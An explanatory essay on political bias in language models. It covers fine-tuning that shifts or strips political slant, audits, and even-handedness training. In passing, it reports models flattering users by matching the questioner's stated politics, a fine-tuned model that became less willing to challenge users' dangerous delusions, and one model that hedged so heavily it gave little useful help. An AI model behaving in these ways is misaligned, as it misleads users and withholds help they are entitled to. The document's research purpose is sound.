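Further training can also remove a political restriction that an earlier developer added. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and users soon found that it avoided topics sensitive to the Chinese government. This was also a commercial problem. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of an investor who asks what would happen to Nvidia's share price if China invaded Taiwan.

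The restriction was in R1 itself. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored and tested them on DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored about 13% of them. Because the researchers chose only prompts that R1 censored, the gap overstates how much more R1 censors overall.

Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 and released the result as R1 1776, named after the year of the Declaration of Independence. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company worked from about 300 censored topics and 40,000 prompts. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes the method as fine-tuning on curated questions and answers. Agiza and colleagues used the same basic technique to make a model partisan.

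In its model card for *R1 1776*, Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". To test this, the company compiled more than 1,000 questions in several languages and used human annotators and AI judges to estimate how likely the model was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. It also reports that mathematics and reasoning scores matched those of the original model. The tests are a reasonable check for remaining censorship but a poor one for bias, because a model can answer every question about Taiwan and still take a side. The removal of censorship may also be fragile. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory, changed the pattern of censorship in Perplexity's model.

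Perplexity deliberately changed a model's political answers and called the result unbiased. Most American readers would probably agree, because they consider the original answers evasive or false. The Chinese government would presumably say the work added a political slant.

### Small, defensible datasets that shifted a model's politics

Agiza and colleagues, like Perplexity, set out to change a model's political answers. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, asked what happens when a company only wants to teach a model about its business. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on small sets of questions and answers, mostly 50 to 200 examples on a single subject, and then tested it on subjects the training had not covered.

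The main training sets used 200 technical questions about economics. One set of answers emphasised efficient markets and government failures, another emphasised market failures and inequality, and a third was balanced. All the answers were in dry academic prose and named no party or politician. The researchers reviewed every answer, and the sets passed OpenAI's own screening for fine-tuning data. Another two sets used 100 questions about musical taste, with answers favouring country music in one set and pop, indie and hip-hop in the other. Further sets imitated ordinary commercial uses, including business finance and workplace policy.

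The researchers then asked each model about ten areas with some political content, such as criminal justice, health and the environment. A GPT-4.1 judge scored the answers from 0 (right-leaning) to 1 (left-leaning). The original model averaged 0.58, slightly left of neutral. Training on the left-leaning or right-leaning economics set shifted the answers in that set's direction in all ten areas, by about 0.20 on average. The shifts extended to everyday subjects such as shopping and food.

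The music results are harder to explain as simple learning. Averaged over the same ten areas, a hundred answers favouring country music moved the model about 0.22 to the right, slightly further than the economics answers did. The hip-hop and pop set moved it about 0.15 to the left. Graham and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the training pushes the model toward the persona of someone who would give such answers, and that the model also takes on that persona's other opinions. Some of the effect may have a cruder cause, since models trained on right-leaning economics also became slightly more likely to recommend turning right at a fork in the road.

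#### Would the same examples in a prompt do as much?

A model might already associate free-market economics with conservative views on crime, so a few examples in its prompt could produce the same shift without training. To test this "few-shot" approach, the researchers put five randomly chosen training examples into the original model's system prompt, with an instruction to keep the same perspective and values on all topics. They repeated the test with five different random draws of examples.

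On new economics questions, prompting produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On other topics, its effect depended on the political direction. For the left-leaning set, prompting moved the model about 0.15 to the left on average, roughly three-quarters of the fine-tuned shift. For the right-leaning set, it moved the model by only about 0.01, compared with 0.20 for fine-tuning, and on criminal justice the prompted model moved left.

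Graham and colleagues recommend few-shot prompting as a cheap preview of fine-tuning's effects. Judging from their results, the preview would be falsely reassuring in some cases. A company that tested the right-leaning economics examples in a prompt would have seen almost no change in the model's other opinions and might have gone ahead with the training.

#### How well the result holds up

GPT-4.1 was scoring answers from models derived from it, which could have biased the scores. The researchers therefore had models from Anthropic and Google, and another from OpenAI, score the same answers, and the shifts correlated at 0.98 or higher across judges. They also ran a test with no judge, in which each model picked between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option. The original model picked the left option 70% of the time, the left-economics model 86% and the right-economics model 42%. These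 figures average both orders of the options, because an earlier version of the test always put the right-leaning option first, which exaggerated most of the rightward shifts.

Other checks support the main finding. Answers about hobbies and practical skills moved by at most 0.05, and scores on school mathematics stayed within one percentage point for all the political sets. The effect did not depend on AI-written training text, since material published by right-leaning think tanks moved the model 0.07 to the right and material from left-leaning ones moved it 0.11 to the left. That material was openly political, so it is a weaker test of spillover between unrelated topics.

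The replication on Google's open model Gemma 3 12B gave less clear-cut results. The left-leaning economics set moved the model 0.09 to the left and the right-leaning set moved it 0.04 to the right, but the balanced set moved it 0.06 to the right, more than the right-leaning set did. The balanced set also moved GPT-4.1 about 0.05 to the right. Perhaps dry economic prose has a mild conservative association, or balanced answers pull a left-leaning model back toward the centre. Either way, part of the measured shift may come from something other than the viewpoint of the answers.

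When the researchers mixed each economics set with an equal number of ordinary requests, the leftward shift fell by half, to 0.10, and the rightward shift nearly disappeared, falling to 0.02. Large developers mix political or fairness-related examples with far more unrelated material, so the effect in a commercial chatbot's main post-training could be much smaller. The experiment is closer to what a small company does when it trains a finished model on a few dozen examples of its own.

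### The diversity-focused workplace dataset

One of the commercial datasets is directly relevant to the charge that fairness work builds a worldview into models. It held 50 questions on topics such as hiring, performance reviews, conflict and office policy, with answers in the style of a human resources (HR) consultant who cares about diversity. The answers tended to attribute individual problems to systemic causes, use the language of legal compliance and put the affected employee's perspective first. An employer might train an HR assistant on a similar dataset.

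| Training set | Examples | Average shift in GPT-4.1 | Average shift in Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 (left) | +0.087 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 (right) | −0.039 |
| Left-leaning business finance | 62 | +0.131 | not reported |
| Right-leaning business finance | 62 | −0.135 | not reported |
| Diversity-focused HR | 50 | +0.152 | +0.046 |

Training GPT-4.1 on fifty answers about office life (the HR set) moved it left on subjects such as the environment and health. The shift was roughly 90% as large as the one produced by 200 left-leaning answers about economics, though other averages in the same paper put the economics shift at 0.20, which would make the ratio closer to three-quarters. In Gemma, the HR set had about half the effect of the economics set. The HR-trained GPT-4.1 also gave more extreme answers to prompts that invited radical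 left-wing views, scoring 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the original's 0.11. On prompts that invited racist or other far-right views, it scored 0.07, slightly below the original's 0.09.

This is the best experimental support in the fine-tuning research for the critics' view. It shows that training on text written to promote fairness at work can change a model's answers on unrelated political questions, even if the developer intended no slant. Such a model could fail the neutral-tool test in *Executive Order 14319*.

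However, the finding rests on one training run per model, and the researchers built no opposite or neutral HR set for comparison. It is therefore unclear how much of the shift came from the views on diversity and how much from the consultant's tone or from HR as a subject. The scoring may also have inflated the shift, because the judge's instructions counted an emphasis on systemic explanations as a sign of left-leaning politics, and the HR answers were full of such explanations. A model that carried this habit into other subjects would score as more left-wing even if its policy positions had not changed. This can't explain the whole shift, though, because HR-trained Gemma also chose left-leaning options more often in the test without a judge (46% of the time, up from 39%).

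The right-leaning finance set, which covered portfolio allocation, revenue forecasts and pricing, moved GPT-4.1 almost as far in the other direction. Fairness material is therefore one example of a general problem with narrow training sets, and a company that trained a model only on investment advice could produce the opposite slant. Much fairness work is also very different from the HR set, and the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of correcting a model's errors about one group.

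The practical lesson for developers is to run political tests after any fine-tuning, even if it has nothing to do with politics. Reviewing the examples isn't enough, because people had already checked these for accuracy and staying on topic.

### "Political neurons" as a possible mechanism

In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined why training a model on one subject would change its political stance on another. They studied neurons in four small open models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Neurons are the individual units in a model's layers, and each produces a number as the model processes a token.

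Researchers fine-tuned one left-leaning and one right-leaning copy of a model for each of six topics, including crime, race and the economy. They ran both copies on the same text and recorded which neurons' activations differed most. They called the neurons that stood out on all six topics general political neurons, and these made up a little over 4% of the total. About another 0.65% stood out only on particular topics.

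A neuron can differ between two copies of a model without causing their political difference, so the researchers tested for causation by inserting neuron values from a right-leaning copy into the original model while it was writing. Inserting the general neurons' values moved the answers right on every topic, while inserting the topic-specific neurons' values moved them mainly on the matching topic. This suggests that training on crime also affects answers about economics because it changes neurons that the model uses for both.

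The researchers then froze the general neurons, so that training could not change them, and fine-tuned the rest on right-leaning text about one topic. They report that this reduced the spillover by about 20% in all four models. In their detailed results for the largest, Llama 3.1 8B, the average spillover score fell from 0.63 to 0.42, or by about a third, so the 20% figure is probably too low. The reduction ranged from nearly half after training on crime to less than a tenth after training on science. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen neurons did not help.

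But most of the spillover remained, so these neurons can't be the full explanation. The test was also somewhat artificial, because the model was instructed to write from "a leaning perspective" and GPT-4o mini then had to label every answer left or right, with no neutral option. And because all the training text was openly political, Zhang and colleagues don't show that the same neurons would carry a preference for country music into opinions about crime. Their finding doesn't confirm the persona explanation, but it is compatible with it, since a persona would have to depend on something the model shares across topics.

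### Training for truthfulness

In 2024 Suyash Fulay of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues found that training a model on facts alone, rather than on opinionated examples, may not keep it from tilting politically. According to *Identifying Political Bias in AI* in Communications of the ACM, they gave three open reward models more than 13,000 political statements written by GPT-3.5. The reward models scored left-leaning statements higher, and the team suspected that the human raters' opinions were the cause.

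To check, they trained another set of reward models on three collections of factual and scientific material, after removing the small amount of political content they found. The models trained on each collection also gave left-leaning statements higher scores. If reward models like these guided a chatbot's training, the exponential formula would magnify even a modest difference in scores.

The article offers two explanations. The datasets that researchers treat as objective may be slanted, or the underlying language models may already have associated truth with certain political positions before the reward training, which may then have strengthened the association. A third possible cause is the test statements. GPT-3.5 wrote both sides, and if its left-leaning statements were more careful or closer to established evidence, a reward model could have favoured them for that reason. Better data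 would fix slanted datasets, and better test statements would fix the third problem, but an association already present in the language model would remain even if the training facts were perfect.

Later experiments don't settle the question. The audit by Korver and colleagues also found that left-leaning models scored higher on politically sensitive questions of fact, which is consistent with either an existing association between truth and the left or poor right-wing training data. But when Graham and colleagues trained Gemma on 100 scientifically accurate answers about food safety, its political answers moved about 0.03 to the right. So training on accurate facts doesn't always move a model left, although food safety is a narrow subject and Gemma writes answers instead of scoring them.

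The food-safety experiments also showed that accurate examples don't guarantee a truthful model. In a second set of examples, the researchers kept the facts correct but used the tone of a wellness magazine. After training on this set, GPT-4.1's score for challenging users who described dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58 out of 1. An agency that asked a vendor only whether its training examples were true would not have learned of this change.

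## Testing for political slant and training a model to be even-handed

Developers need a test to catch side effects like these, but the tests in use often disagree. In 2025 and 2026, different testers found xAI's Grok left-leaning, right-leaning and almost perfectly even-handed. They tested different versions and measured different things: which options a model picks on a questionnaire, how slanted its answers look to readers, whether an answer gives one side's arguments or both, and whether the model gives equally thorough help with opposing requests. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

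### Questionnaires

The simplest test is to give a model a political quiz written for people. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Weighted sums of the answers give an economic score, from left to right, and a social score, from libertarian to authoritarian.

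Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that researchers in ten of twelve earlier studies had forced the model to choose by instructing it to pick an option. When they left that instruction out, three of the four GPT models they tested never picked one, and even the model that picked most often, out of ten, failed to do so about a quarter of the time. They read 100 of these non-answers and found that the model had argued both sides in 63 and refused outright in only six. A score obtained by forcing a choice therefore describes a choice that a model might rarely make in an ordinary conversation.

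Small changes in wording also moved the forced scores. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceived" the statements, its economic score went from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4, on scales from −10 to 10. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements. Its two most distant results were farther apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were on the test's website in 2020. Both models in this part of the study, now long out of date, stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings, so the direction of the slant was much steadier than its size. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test on similar grounds, citing evidence that different questionnaires show the same direction.

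Further training moves the scores too, even when the training text has nothing to do with politics. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four small open models on eight datasets, half of them political. Across the test's two scales, scores shifted by a statistically significant amount in 26 of 32 comparisons after training on non-political text, and in 24 of 32 after training on political text. Kamal and colleagues argue that the test may not be valid for models, because training on mathematical formulae can move a model's score but formulae don't change a person's politics.

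Another explanation is that the models really changed. Graham and colleagues found, mostly using open-ended questions, that answers about country music moved GPT-4.1 to the right on unrelated subjects. A statistically significant shift can also be small, and it can go in either direction. The result is a good reason not to assume that political training text caused a change in score, but it is a weaker reason to abandon questionnaires.

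#### The model's guess about who is asking

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that the questioner's stated politics had a much larger influence on the results. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Political Compass Test and questions from the Pew Research Center, whose surveys record how Democrats and Republicans answered. On the 500 most partisan Pew questions, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' 70% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. When the researchers added a sentence in which the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican and asked for the model's view, that share fell to between 14% and 43%. When the questioner claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85% and 93%.

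Törnberg and Schimmel think the models already treat an anonymous questioner as someone on the left. When they asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time. Asked to describe the questioner, they nearly always described a researcher, a pollster or an academic.

The phrase "As a conservative Republican" might work as an instruction to sound conservative. The researchers reply that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right, which they think an obedient model with fixed views would not do. This is weak evidence against the objection, because a model that simply played a conservative would also have further to move if it started further left. The models' expectations about the questioner are better evidence.

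Still, those expectations probably don't explain most of the leftward lean. On the 30 most partisan questions, claiming to be a conservative Republican moved the models by 0.47 on the researchers' scale, while claiming to be a retiree or an ordinary American moved them right by only about 0.03. A tendency to agree with statements doesn't explain the lean either. By the researchers' count, 36 statements in the Political Compass Test express right-wing views and only 20 express left-wing views, so a model that agreed with everything would score on the right.

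A model's questionnaire score may also be a poor guide to how it performs other tasks. Sakhawat, Islam and Farhin (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that these scores did not significantly predict models' errors in classifying the political bias of texts. And a left–right scale fits some countries badly. In the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), the computer scientist Stephanie Brandl reports that popular chatbots favoured certain parties on a voting-advice quiz from Denmark's 2022 election. A Danish voter who asks a chatbot for advice would want to know which parties it favours.

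### Ratings by readers of both parties

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. They perceived the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's, where they saw the least. Models from xAI, which advertises its lack of bias, had the second-highest perceived slant.

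Republicans saw more slant than Democrats, but Democrats still saw a leftward slant in seven companies' models. This agreement is the study's main strength because it makes the result hard to dismiss as one party's complaint about answers it dislikes.

Readers can mistake accuracy for bias, however, and Hall concedes that an answer they find neutral may be wrong. The problem is smaller for questions that depend mainly on values. For example, a model from Alibaba argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or the possibility that executions deter crime. Readers called the answer left-leaning without having to settle any disputed fact. But they couldn't have told from balanced answers to such questions that a model would refuse to write a speech for one side.

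### One-sided answers in the 2026 audits

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports how often six chatbots gave only one side's arguments when the Washington Post tested them in mid-2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%. The figures were 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, gave only left-leaning arguments half the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 7% of its answers and presented both sides in the rest. The companies have since released newer models.

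The Decoder objects that on some of the topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights, so a one-sided answer might be correct. That may explain some answers, but not GPT-5.5's answers favoring higher taxes on the wealthy or opposing the death penalty, which most Americans support. Disagreements on those two issues are about values and priorities.

Grok gave an exclusively right-leaning answer on transgender rights, in line with Elon Musk's public position, and The Decoder infers that someone at xAI intervened. The match suggests intervention, but confirming it would take evidence such as a system prompt or training examples.

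Forum AI tested four chatbots with more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Because that figure combines three faults, it doesn't show how common bias was. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) adds that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. The Post had found that Grok's one-sided answers more often leaned left, perhaps because Grok responds differently to questions about news and questions about policy.

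### How OpenAI tests for objectivity

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets the goal that ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control. The company's test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from angry liberal through neutral to angry conservative. On immigration, the angry liberal question includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the angry conservative one includes the claim that the country "is being invaded".

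GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, grades each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side when the user hadn't asked for that
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI gives worst-case scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. These numbers are hard to interpret because the company tested no competitor's model. Even the reference answers its staff wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero. OpenAI intends to use the test to guide training as well as to measure slant, but doesn't describe the training.

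The company also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most use of ChatGPT has nothing to do with politics, so this is a poor guide to how often its political answers are biased. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, for example, almost 1% of the political responses could be biased and the estimate would still be correct.

Angry liberal prompts reduced objectivity more than angry conservative ones. This is compatible with Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that models adapted much more to a conservative questioner, because how far a model moves is a different measure from how objective it is. A model that starts left of centre can move a long way toward a conservative user and end up near the middle, while a small move toward a liberal user takes it further from balance.

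### How Anthropic trains and tests for even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines even-handedness as treating opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions and to be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would accept. It encourages this partly through a system prompt and partly through "character training", which uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a list of written traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to respect "the importance of traditional values and institutions" alongside progressive views.

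These traits are political choices, as critics of the companies would expect. But because Anthropic has published some of them, critics can object to a particular sentence, which they can't do when a company keeps its rater guidelines secret.

Anthropic tested the result with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A pair might ask for a persuasive essay on each party's health policy, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic also measured how often each model refused and how often it mentioned the other side's arguments.

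Both OpenAI and Anthropic therefore grade their own products with their own models, and choose the topics, marking scheme and settings. Anthropic tested Claude with its system prompt but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, which may have helped Claude. But it ranked two competitors above its own models and published the test for others to use. When GPT-5 regraded a sample of the answers, it agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of even-handedness judgments, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. High agreement makes the scores repeatable, but graders trained on similar text could make the same mistakes.

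Researchers outside Anthropic have since run its test on newer models. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 90% for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 82% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 53% for Grok 4.3. Grok 4 scored 96% in an earlier run with different settings, so the gap between the two Grok scores may overstate the decline.

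GPT-5.5 scored 90% on Anthropic's test, but 80% of its answers to the Washington Post gave only left-leaning arguments. Both results can be correct, because a model might write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax, yet argue for the tax whenever a user asks whether it's a good idea. Anthropic's test mostly measures the essays, while the Post measured replies to direct questions.

### Political Consistency Training

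Phan and colleagues wanted to reduce a kind of slant that is hard to see in any single answer, where a model applies different standards to similar requests. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it listed the religion's harms at length. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and criticised extremist movements and the laws of some countries.

To measure this, the researchers matched 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded ones, such as socialism with capitalism and Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan. They asked models to argue that each subject was good, bad, right or wrong, in five wordings, which made 1,000 pairs of requests. Two judges, both language models following written instructions, then scored the answers. For sentiment consistency, a judge compared the two answers in each pair for differences in framing, using a list of 38 techniques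 such as loaded words and selective doubt. For helpfulness consistency, a judge rated each answer's helpfulness separately.

The name "helpfulness consistency" is misleading because the score averages all answers instead of comparing the two sides. A model that fully helped the left and never helped the right would score 50%, the same as a model that half-helped everyone. Only a score near 100% guarantees that the model treats both sides similarly.

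The training method, Political Consistency Training, works as follows:

1. A language model filters Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, which has about 1,000 entries, down to roughly 500 with a clear left and right side in US or Western politics.
2. From these topics the researchers make 500 helpfulness prompts, such as "Tell me how good X is" or "Tell me how bad X is", where X is a policy, position or person on one side.
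3. They also make 500 sentiment prompts of the form "Tell me about X". For each, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes two sample answers, called anchors, one with a subtle left-wing spin and one with a subtle right-wing spin.
4. The model in training answers the prompts, and Gemini scores the answers. On sentiment prompts it places each answer on a scale from 1 (like the left anchor) to 5 (like the right anchor), and it also rates helpfulness from 0 to 2.
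5. A reinforcement-learning program compares several answers to the same prompt and makes those with higher rewards more likely.

The reward depends on the type of prompt:

helpfulness prompt: reward = H(helpfulness score)

sentiment prompt: reward = B(slant score) × A(extra helpfulness score)

| Judge's score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, for helpfulness | −4 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 2 |
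| B, for slant (3 is balanced) | not used | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| A, for extra helpfulness | 0 | 1 | 3 | not used | not used | not used |

Suppose the prompt is "Tell me about gun control". A balanced, informative answer scores 4 × 3 = 12. An informative answer with a strong slant in either direction scores 1 × 3 = 3. A balanced answer that avoids the substance scores 4 × 1 = 4, and a useless answer scores 0 however balanced it is. If the program added the two numbers instead of multiplying them, a useless but balanced answer would still score 4.

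#### Why one judge is not enough

A model trained only to be balanced could learn to add too many caveats to every political answer. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, illustrates this problem. It scored 48.6% on sentiment consistency, the highest of the Claude models tested, but only 24.4% on helpfulness. Training only for helpfulness could instead produce a model that writes enthusiastic propaganda for whichever side the user names, with different rhetorical tricks for each.

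Instructions can produce the same trade-off. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, its sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8% and its helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

### What the training achieved

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba, and had GPT-5.5 judge the results. The last column gives scores on Anthropic's test.

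| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness (Anthropic's test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
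| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% | not reported |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

After training on only about a thousand prompts, a small model scored higher than every large model tested on both of the researchers' measures. It still had the highest scores when models from Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek judged the answers, although its sentiment consistency fell to 45.2% with DeepSeek as judge.

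The comparison favours the trained model because it was trained on almost the same task. "Tell me how good X is" appears in both the training and the test, and the judges in both use the same list of techniques. The rise from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's test is stronger evidence because its prompts are quite different from those used in training. Still, a score of 61.5% means that many pairs differ somewhat in framing, and Grok 4.1 Fast did better on two of the five wordings.

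Training a model to treat both sides alike can greatly reduce unequal treatment and still leave a slant in the model's own choices. Phan and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of policies and placed it on an axis where simulated versions of Joe Biden and Donald Trump stood at −9.4 and +9.7. Training moved the model from −8.1 to −5.0, closer to the centre but still on the left.

The training also reduced a racial inequality that it hadn't targeted. In forced choices between outcomes for different groups, the original model's choices implied a lower value for the lives of every non-white group than for those of white people. Training reduced the typical gap from a factor of about 38 to about 3.3. Forced choices have the weaknesses described above, and this is one small model, but the result is evidence against the idea that developers must choose between political balance and fairness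 to racial groups.

### Who chooses the two ends

Political Consistency Training rewards answers halfway between two anchors, so whoever writes the anchors decides where the centre is. Suppose the left-wing anchor on the minimum wage mentions a few benefits of raising it, while the right-wing anchor presents it as a disaster for small firms. An answer halfway between them leans right. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a model would learn any such imbalance. They audited the anchors, but checked only whether each one leaned the intended way and whether the two were easy to tell apart, so a mild left-wing anchor and a strong right-wing one could still have passed. Gemini's anchors were usable 97.6% of the time by these criteria.

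The score also depends on which subjects are paired. The test set matches Islam with Christianity, empathy with logic, and the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker with the far-right commentator Nick Fuentes. If a model describes Fuentes more harshly than Piker, it may be biased, or Fuentes may have said worse things. The score can't distinguish these explanations, because the researchers paired the two on the assumption that they deserve similar treatment.

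The midpoint can also differ from majority opinion. Most Americans support the death penalty, but an answer halfway between activists on each side would not take a position. Phan and colleagues suggest that developers could instead aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that deliberates before recommending a policy. Someone would still have to choose the country and frame the questions.

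### False balance and questions of fact

Treating two sides equally is a mistake when the evidence favours one of them. A model that gave the same space and confidence to the claims that vaccines do and do not cause autism would be balanced but badly misleading. Phan and colleagues include false balance in their list of manipulative techniques. Their judge must therefore penalise a model both for treating two sides differently without good reason and for treating them alike when one is a fringe view. Telling which fault applies requires assessing the evidence.

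Hall accepts that some matters of fact or principle should outweigh readers' perceptions of slant, and he calls neutrality "not a panacea". It is sensible to test factual accuracy and even-handedness separately, using error rates for questions that have known answers and paired prompts for disputes about values. Many political questions involve both facts and values. For example, researchers can study whether the death penalty deters murder, but whether a deterrent effect would justify it is a question of values. A good answer can be firm about the evidence and even-handed about the values, but a single "bias" score would not show whether a model had done both.

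### Whether neutrality is possible

The US government requires neutral models, but Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that nobody can build them. They point out that a moderate position is still political and that silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Judging neutrality by its consequences requires predictions that nobody can make reliably, and judging it by intent requires knowing what developers were thinking. Training data and human raters add their own slants.

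They also doubt that people would always want neutrality. Neutrality respects users' freedom to make up their own minds, and it's sensible where reasonable people disagree. But some users prefer a model with opinions, companies have free-speech rights, and if one side's sources are less reliable, including both sides' sources equally makes answers worse.

Fisher and colleagues nevertheless want developers to get closer to neutrality. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in holding that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They describe eight ways to approach it and rate each for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control.

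| Technique | What the developer does | Where it falls short, in their rating |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Makes the model decline the question | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | Has it give related facts but no direct answer | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | Has it present all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | Labels the slant of each answer | Safety, fairness |
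| Uniform neutrality | Keeps answers the same whatever background information comes with the question | User control |
| Reflective neutrality | Gives each user a model that shares the user's slant | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | Publishes the slant of the whole model | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Relies on many models with different slants | Safety, clarity |

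These techniques can conflict. Uniform neutrality requires a model to answer a question in about the same way whatever background information comes with it. The models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested failed this requirement badly when the questioner's party changed, and behaved more like the reflective kind. Refusals can also create a slant if the model refuses one side more often than the other, which only a comparison of paired requests would reveal.

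*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) supports this approach with the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. Rawls considered neutrality of effect impossible because any institution that educates people will influence what they believe. The same is true of a chatbot with many millions of users. But its developer can still avoid trying to favour either side and apply the same rules to both.

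This distinction weakens the argument that neutrality is impossible. The lack of a neutral political position is a serious problem for a developer who trains a model toward a midpoint, but much less of one for a developer who checks whether the model wrote two opposing essays with equal care, because that comparison needs no central position. Someone must still decide which requests count as equivalent. That is a political judgment too, but a smaller one that outsiders can inspect and dispute.

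Treating political views with equal care doesn't answer every objection. Hall warns that cautious, balanced answers could reinforce the status quo, and someone who thinks present policy is a grave injustice could reasonably call that a slant. He sees some appeal in competing models with different politics, since no company would then dictate values to everyone, but he worries that people would choose models that only confirm what they already believe. In *AI's Political Architecture*, he argues that until there are better ways to measure bias, technology executives will in effect decide which way the models lean. Competition hasn't yet produced much variety. In the Post's audit, even Gab's openly conservative chatbot gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

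## Instructions, rewritten prompts and filters applied when the model is used

A company can change its chatbot's political leaning without retraining it, by changing the text the model receives, the sources it searches, its internal activations as it generates text, or the answers that reach the user. Because the trained parameters stay the same, these changes can take effect almost immediately and be reversed just as quickly. xAI traced Grok's worst political failures of 2025 to changes of this kind, and the problems with Google's Gemini images in 2024 may have had a similar cause.

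### Five ways to change the answer but not the model

A chatbot's model treats the system prompt and the conversation so far as one text and predicts what comes next. A sentence in the system prompt therefore affects the probability of every token in the answer, as the user's words do. If the operator deletes the sentence, it no longer affects new conversations.

Hidden rewriting changes the user's prompt before it reaches the model. For example, if someone asks for a picture of a nurse, a program might add "of any sex or ethnicity" before passing the request to an image model. This could correct a model that draws every nurse as a young white woman. The same addition would make no sense in a request for a portrait of Florence Nightingale, and the user would not see the words that caused the odd picture.

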